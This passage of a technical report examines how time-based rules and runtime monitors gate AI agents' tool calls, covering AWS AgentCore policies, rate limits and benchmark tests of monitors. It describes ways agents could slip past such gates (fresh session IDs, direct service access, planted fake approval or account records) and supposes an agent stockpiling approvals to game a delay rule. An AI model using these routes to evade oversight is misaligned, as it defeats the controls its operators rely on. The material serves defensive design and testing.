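        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The line with `input.version` requires the review to be of the version that the agent now wants to deploy. The next line excludes reviews that ended in a rejection. The rule follows the pattern of AWS's main example, in which an agent may sell shares if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. That example doesn't limit how often the agent can use an approval, so after one approval to sell 100 shares, the agent could sell 100 shares repeatedly until the hour was over.

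The approval has to be in the agent's own history. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway identifies a session by its ID and the caller's identity. If a reviewer approves a version under her own login, her approval therefore goes into a different session, even if she uses the same session ID. The agent should instead call a review tool that asks the reviewer and returns her answer. That tool has to check who is answering, because the gate receives only the tool's reply.

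#### Minimum ages

The windows in AWS's documentation all run back from the present, and none starts at an earlier moment. A minimum age is still possible by combining two of them. To require that an approval be between two and 24 hours old, the company can demand an approval in the past 24 hours and none in the past two:

`formerly within 24h` approve(v) `&& !(formerly within 2h` approve(v)`)`.

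(This line abbreviates the events.) A new approval restarts the wait. If it shouldn't, the rule can check whether there are more approvals in the past 24 hours than in the past two hours, which means at least one is between two and 24 hours old. AWS's examples use only one count per rule, so the company should check that the engine accepts two.

The first version can fail if the agent repeatedly asks the review tool whether an approval has arrived. Each positive answer is a new event with its own timestamp, so if the agent asks every hour, the latest answer would never reach the minimum age of two hours.

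The company's actual rule, with a minimum age of 24 hours, doesn't work in AgentCore because AWS limits each window to 24 hours. An approval leaves the window just as it becomes old enough. The review tool could calculate the age and report whether the version has a valid approval between 24 and 72 hours old. The gate would then require only a positive answer from the past minute. But the review tool would now perform the important check, and the gate would miss a revocation that came after the tool's answer.

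#### Permits and forbids

A Dogwood rule either permits or forbids an action. The gate allows a request if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. So if one rule permits deployments after an approval and another permits them after a successful test, the agent can deploy an approved version that failed its tests. To require both, the company can put both conditions into one permit rule, or permit deployments in general and forbid any that are missing an approval or a successful test.

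AWS's walkthrough for a banking agent gets this wrong. It writes several of the agent's seven requirements as separate permits for the same trade. One permits a trade if the agent looked up a market price within the past 30 seconds. Because one permit is enough, the agent could make a $30,000 trade without approval right after a price lookup, even though another requirement is that trades over $25,000 be approved.

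Three of the individual rules also differ from their descriptions.

| Description | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| a trade must use a portfolio that the client lookup returned | compares the client profile's number and ignores the portfolio |
| the agent's trades may not exceed $60,000 in total | adds up costs in price lookups instead of trades |
| the agent may not trade after 15 minutes without contact with an advisor | allows trades only after 15 minutes without contact |

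People at AWS published a rule that does the opposite of what they intended, so the company should expect to make similar mistakes. It should test each rule with at least one call that the gate must allow and one that it must refuse. These two tests would have exposed the reversed AWS rule.

AgentCore also has a `LOG_ONLY` mode, in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them. As with a monitor's reports, the log can show more denials than the number of calls the gate would block.

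Another AWS product, Greenlight, uses a language model to draft rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Greenlight also uses mathematical reasoning to look for conflicts between rules. It is unclear how much this helps with timed rules, because InfoQ reported in August 2026 that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions.

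#### Quotas and lost histories

AWS limits each window to 24 hours, each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, and each policy to three temporal operators. The approval rule with a minimum age uses two operators, and adding a recent test would use the third.

| Company rule | Possible in AgentCore? |
|---|---|
| at most ten payments in any hour | yes, within one session |
| at most 50 payments in any 24 hours | yes, within one session |
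| at most 300 payments in any 30 days | no, the window is too long |
| never pay the same invoice twice | only for invoices paid in the past 24 hours |
| acknowledgement within five minutes | no, this needs an enforcer that acts |

InfoQ lists rules about what must eventually happen among AWS's plans for Dogwood, along with windows tied to the calendar.

When the company adds or changes a temporal policy, AgentCore ends all active sessions that use the engine's temporal policies, and the agent has to start a new one with an empty history. As with any gate that starts without a history, this is safe for approvals but resets every count and total. If an agent has spent $4,900 of a $5,000 daily cap when somebody changes an unrelated temporal policy, it can spend another $5,000 the same day. The company could make such changes at a quiet time and, as after a crash, block payments until the longest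 window has passed.

### Actions that bypass the gate

A gateway can refuse only the calls that go through it. If an agent uses a stolen or forgotten key to call the payment service directly, the gateway neither blocks nor counts the payment. AWS also warns that temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent's runtime environment when the two are in different AWS accounts or regions.

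Coding agents are especially hard to confine because they can run programs they wrote themselves. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS sandbox that isolates an agent on a developer's computer and sends its actions through four checkpoints, one each for shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. All four use Dogwood rules and write to the same history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python program. If each checkpoint kept its own history, the rule would not block an agent that read the data through one checkpoint and sent it out through another.

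In another example, a rule lets an agent post to the messaging service Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt within that time returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it has to wait. Without such a message, an agent may treat the refusal as a technical fault and try again at once.

If a developer gives the agent direct access to a folder, the agent's reads and writes there don't appear in the history. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, also acknowledges that the sandbox relies on complex code and that an error in that code could let an agent get around the rules.

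Other systems express rules about an agent's history without measuring time. Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, 2025) checks a tool call while the language model is still generating it and steers the model towards a call that follows the rules. Its rules concern the order of calls, such as authenticating a user before reading that user's data. MI9 (Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's events against finite-state machines, which also track only order unless someone adds timers.

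### Which actions a limit counts together

Even a correct limit fails if its count covers too few of the agent's actions. According to AWS, AgentCore keeps a separate count for each session, and AWS recommends a new session for each conversation. An agent that handles 40 conversations in an hour could therefore make 400 payments under a limit of ten an hour. If the agent can choose its own session IDs, it can start a new session for every payment, and the limit has no effect.

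A program that the agent can't change should therefore set the session ID. When a request passes through AgentCore's gateway to an agent that runs on AWS's servers, AWS puts the ID into a signed token, which the agent's later tool calls carry automatically. When software calls the gateway directly, that software chooses the ID.

AWS's documentation states that a request without the ID fails if the engine has a temporal policy, but its walkthrough states that the gateway creates an ID. If the walkthrough is right, an agent would get an empty history each time it left out the ID. The company should test which happens before it relies on a limit.

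To enforce a limit per account, the company can use one session ID for everything an account does. With many agents, even a limit per account may not be enough. Anthropic gave a figure of about 30,000 concurrent agents in September 2026. Suppose a company had that many, each with its own account, and a maximum payment of $500.

| Limit | Most payments in an hour | Largest possible loss in an hour |
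|---|---|---|
| ten an hour for each account | 300,000 | $150 million |
| 3,000 an hour for the fleet | 3,000 | $1.5 million |
| ten an hour for the fleet | 10 | $5,000 |

The last limit is too low for ordinary work, since each agent could make only one payment every 125 days. If each agent normally makes one payment a day, the fleet makes 1,250 an hour on average, so a limit of 3,000 an hour leaves room for busy periods.

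The company needs both the fleet limit and the limit per account. Without a limit per account, a single faulty agent could make 3,000 payments in an hour, and the gate would then refuse the other agents' payments. The limit per account isn't enough by itself, because an error that affects all agents, such as a faulty update to their shared instructions, could still cause 300,000 wrong payments.

AgentCore's sessions aren't suitable for the fleet limit. On a gateway that checks identities, agents with different accounts can't share a session. If they all used one account and one session, authorising one call at a time would create a bottleneck. If each agent made a tool call every ten seconds, the gateway would have to make 3,000 decisions a second, so each could take at most a third of a millisecond.

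AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes a separate feature that can count calls per caller or per tool across sessions. But its windows are only a second or a minute long, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. If the limit has to be a whole number, the lowest one that still allows payments is one a minute, or 60 an hour and 1,440 a day. The feature also counts every request as one, so it can't limit the amount paid.

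These limits also fail open, meaning the gateway allows requests when the service that counts them is unavailable. AWS advises against relying on the limits alone for security. Setting a caller's limit to zero blocks it completely and can serve as an emergency stop, but the change can take 30 seconds to take effect. The looping accounting agent, at its usual speed, would make about 125 more calls in that time.

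For the fleet limit, the company can put one more gate directly in front of the payment service. This gate would check only payments, about one every three seconds on average, instead of every tool call. It can enforce the limit exactly with a ring buffer of 3,000 timestamps, which takes up 24 kilobytes. Since every payment has to pass this gate, it also counts payments from agents that started a new session or bypassed the tool gateway. If the gate loses its history or can't be reached, the payment service should refuse payments.

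## What tests on recorded agent logs show

A company can test its rules by running a monitor on old logs, so that no agent has to act and no money is at risk. Kekatos and colleagues did this with MonPoly and three public collections of agent logs. AgentDojo contains runs in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and in most of them an attacker has hidden instructions in text that the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking tool calls that ends in a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

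They wrote five rules, each of which forbids one type of risky action without an earlier approval. The types are deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data to others, and operating a device or changing its settings. A rule "fires" when the monitor reports a violation of it.

| Logs | Harmful runs in which a rule fired | Harmless runs in which a rule fired |
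|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The 29.3% false-alarm rate comes from 123 harmless runs, so its 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. Even 22.0% is too high for a rule that blocks actions. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the rules would produce about 70 correct reports and 2,900 false ones in 10,000 runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using these rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block actions.

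### Why the rules fire on ordinary work

The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the condition "no earlier approval" is always true and the rules fire on every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of suspicious keywords would give the same results. In the banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of the successful attacks but also in 79.2% of the harmless runs, because ordinary bank customers also ask for payments.

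A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks. Some of these early reports may have been unrelated to the attack, because a run counts as a detection even if the rule fired on a payment the user wanted.

Errors in labelling events also affected the rates. A program assigned each tool a type based on keywords in its name. The first list of keywords for approvals included "ack", for acknowledgements, which also occurs in "slack". Inviting somebody to Slack therefore counted as an approval, and no rule could report a violation for the rest of the run. Correcting this and some similar errors raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

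On STAC, three other monitors found the same number of violations as MonPoly. One of them, VeriMon, has a computer-checked proof of correctness. An error in MonPoly's evaluation is therefore unlikely, but the agreement doesn't show that the labels were right.

### No timestamps and few approvals

The most important finding for timed rules is that none of the three collections records when a call happened, only the order of the calls, so no one can tell from these logs whether an approval was 23 or 25 hours old. MonPoly needs a numeric timestamp for each event, so Kekatos and colleagues used the event's position in the log for STAC and gave the rule a window of a million positions, which covers the whole log.

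Adding timestamps to the logs wouldn't be enough to test an approval rule, because the logs also need to contain approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and cannot answer a proposal later. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful call.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave permission before the change. τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

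### Timed rules on invented logs

Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs, with times in whole hours, to test time windows. They tested the two maximum ages mentioned earlier, 24 hours for a consent to export data and 8 hours for an authorisation to execute a command.

| Action | Hour of the action | Hour of the latest consent or authorisation | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| export | 12 | 0 | 12 hours | allowed |
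| export | 48 | 0 | 48 hours | violation |
| export | 60 | 50 | 10 hours | allowed |
| command | 6 | 0 | 6 hours | allowed |
| command | 40 | 0 | 40 hours | violation |
| command | 48 | 44 | 4 hours | allowed |

A rule about order alone would allow all six actions. The tests therefore show that MonPoly can give different verdicts on the same action depending on how much time has passed. They don't show how often real agents act on expired consent, whether doing so causes harm, or how much ordinary work the rules would block.

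None of the ages is close to a limit, so tests on these logs also can't detect mistakes at the ends of the intervals. In one such mismatch, Kekatos and colleagues describe the consent as less than 24 hours old, but their formula uses [0,24], which accepts a consent that is exactly 24 hours old. In the second log, an event called "request" serves as the authorisation. In a company where somebody can turn down a request, the rule would have to refer to the answer.

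A larger test used 1,400 artificial logs, including cases just inside and just outside the time windows, and MonPoly judged all of them correctly. The labels came from the same rules that MonPoly checked, so the perfect score confirms only that it evaluates the formulas correctly.

All the timed rules in the study set either a maximum age or the limit, described earlier, on operating a device. None sets a minimum age or a response deadline, so the company's approval delay and its five-minute alert rule have not been tested even in this way.

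### When the history is false

One rule that Kekatos and colleagues tried on AgentDojo does depend on what happened earlier. It fires only if the agent pays somebody who hasn't appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data it has read. On the banking tasks, this condition reduced the payment rule's false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

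They also compared the two rules on 700 harmless banking runs by many models. The new rule fired in 75 fewer runs, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. They report that the reduction is statistically significant, but this adds little beyond its size, because the new rule can fire only where the old one does and so could not have fired in more runs.

A weakness of the new rule is that it accepts any text that looks like account data. Kekatos and colleagues took the 403 attacked runs in which the rule had fired and added one line to the text of each, naming the attacker's account. When the line resembled an account record, the rule stopped firing in 94% of the runs. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs.

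They then changed both rules to trust a name only if it came in the answer to a look-up that the agent had made. The planted lines stopped having any effect on the rules, which fired as often as before on attacks and on harmless runs. The change wouldn't help against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the look-up or who can forge a matching look-up. The two versions perform identically on logs without planted lines, so a test has to include an attacker who plants them to show which version is sound.

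Timed rules can have the same weakness. If the company's gate accepted any text that resembled an approval with yesterday's date, a single planted line could satisfy the minimum age of 24 hours. The gate should accept only approvals that the review tool returns in answer to a call, and should use its own clock to record when each one arrives. The agent would then be unable to use even a forged approval for 24 hours, which gives people time to notice it.

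### What a log should record

Different timed rules need different parts of the twelve-field log that Kekatos and colleagues propose.

| Field | Use in timed rules |
|---|---|
| timestamp | every age, deadline and window |
| tool, action | recognising the events that a rule mentions |
| object | matching an approval to the version the agent deploys |
| recipient | matching an approval to a payee, or limiting payments to each supplier |
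| approval ID | preventing a second use of the same approval |
| actor, session ID | deciding which actions a limit counts together |
| state before, state after | measuring how long a condition lasted, such as administrator rights |
| source, trust domain | rejecting records that an attacker could have written |

Every timed rule needs the timestamp and a way to recognise the event, and the spacing rule for payments needs nothing else. The three collections record the tool and the action, and some runs also identify the object or recipient.

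The list has no separate field for an amount, which is required to check a spending limit. It also has no separate field for whether the gate refused a call, or whether the call was still running, had succeeded or had failed. Without that information, an auditor can't tell whether three parallel transfers broke a limit. The company should add both fields, along with the unique transaction number required for counts and sums.

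### Results with agents that could respond

A replayed log can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Agent-C on running agents. Agent-C checks each call against rules about order while the model is generating it. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, and wrote 34 more in which the user wants something forbidden.

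With Agent-C, every run followed the rules and no forbidden request succeeded, for all five models tested. This is largely because Agent-C is designed to refuse every call that breaks its rules. Its effect on ordinary tasks is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of the retail tasks with Agent-C and 76.5% without it. On the airline tasks, it completed 43.5% with Agent-C and 42.0% without it.

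These percentages leave out tasks that an agent completed while breaking a rule. An unguarded agent may have completed some tasks this way, so the comparison doesn't show how much legitimate work Agent-C prevented. But a refusal can also help. In one case, an agent tried to open an order before identifying the customer. After Agent-C refused the call, the agent identified the customer and completed the task.

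An ordinary task run on Qwen3-32B, an open model, took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. Agent-C's rule language has no time intervals, and "before" refers only to the order of the calls. A rule about hours would need a separate function that looks up the time and returns the result, much like the review tool that calculates an approval's age for AgentCore.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. It can block calls and check finished logs. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent. Each rule has one part about the agent and one about its surroundings. For example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, provided that another service supplies valid authorisations. Separating the two parts helps an operator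 see whether the agent or its surroundings failed.

They tested it with running agents on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
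| a second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. In the healthcare tasks, ContrAgent reduced completion from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, even though it was free to.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo, with far fewer false alarms than the five general rules. Across 22 models, their rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Much of the difference from the general rules is probably because the legitimate targets for each task came partly from the benchmark's reference solution, which a company would not have for new tasks.

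On R-Judge, Xiao and colleagues' rules caught 87% of the unsafe records, against 23.6% for the general rules. Kekatos and colleagues had attributed their low rate to harms that depend on what a text means, and argued that other rule-based checkers would do no better. The newer result casts doubt on that, but Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from the benchmark's list of risks, so the rules may do worse on other logs.

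On a laptop, ContrAgent's median checking time was 0.10 milliseconds per call on SOPBench, 0.16 on AgentDojo and 0.59 on another benchmark. On R-Judge, it was 0.04 milliseconds per record. ContrAgent can read the time since an earlier event, but this feature is outside the formal model, and Xiao and colleagues report no result for a rule that uses it. Their example "at most two transfers" applies to a whole session, so it limits the total number of transfers, not the rate.

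ContrAgent can also require that the agent's next action be a particular tool call, and refuse anything else. This is a deadline counted in actions instead of minutes. An agent that stops acting can leave the requirement unmet for hours, and ContrAgent records the failure only when the session ends.

Predictive monitors try to intervene before a violation is certain. Xiao and colleagues describe one called ProbGuard, which estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold, but they didn't include it in their experiments. For the company's alert rule, such a monitor would have to predict whether an engineer will respond in the remaining minutes, so predicting the agent's next few actions wouldn't be enough.

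### A fair test of a deadline or a rate limit

A test of timed rules needs a simulated clock. The τ-bench tasks took about eight minutes on average with Qwen3-32B. If such a run had real timestamps, all its events would fall within the same 24 hours, so no approval would expire. The test environment should write the timestamps itself and move the clock forward, for example by 23 hours between an approval and the agent's next turn.

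Each case can then have two versions that differ only in timing, such as a deployment 23 hours and 59 minutes after the approval and one exactly 24 hours after. The gate should refuse the first and allow the second. The same runs should also be checked against the rule without its time limit. If the rule prevents just as much harm without it, the time limit only adds refusals.

The harmful runs used to test a rate limit should include fast loops, slow loops, parallel calls and agents that spread their payments over several sessions. The test should measure how much the agent spent before the limit stopped it, because counting only whether the loop was detected would give the same score to a limit that refuses the 11th payment and one that refuses the 301st.

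The harmless runs should include busy days, such as the morning when 25 invoices arrive. A refused payment may go through an hour later, so the test should report separately how many legitimate actions the gate refused, how long they were delayed, and how many never happened. It should also report the results for each rule. On τ²-bench, the fourth benchmark that Xiao and colleagues used, there was no task that Claude 3.7 completed without a violation in all four attempts. The main cause was a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed without a violation in all four attempts rose to between 19% and 59%, depending on the type of task.

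A test needs about 300 independent harmless runs, with no disruptions, to show with 95% confidence that a gate disrupts fewer than 1% of such runs. With AgentDojo's 123 runs, the test could only show that the rate is below about 2.4%, even if the gate disrupted none of them.

Finally, a test can show how an agent adapts to refusals only if the agent is running. Kekatos and colleagues leave this to future work. A test could record every proposed call, the gate's decision, the message the agent received and what the agent did next. The agent may wait and try again when the rule allows, ask a person for approval, retry at once, give up, or pursue the same goal through another tool. Comparing a bare refusal with a message that gives the earliest permitted time would show whether the message, rather than the limit, causes some of the lost work.

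The test should cover several simulated days, because an agent that has encountered a rule once may plan around it. For example, it might request approvals for versions it may never deploy, so that it always has an approval that is old enough. Every deployment would still satisfy the rule, but the reviewers would have more to read and might read it less carefully. Counting unused approvals would reveal these extra requests.
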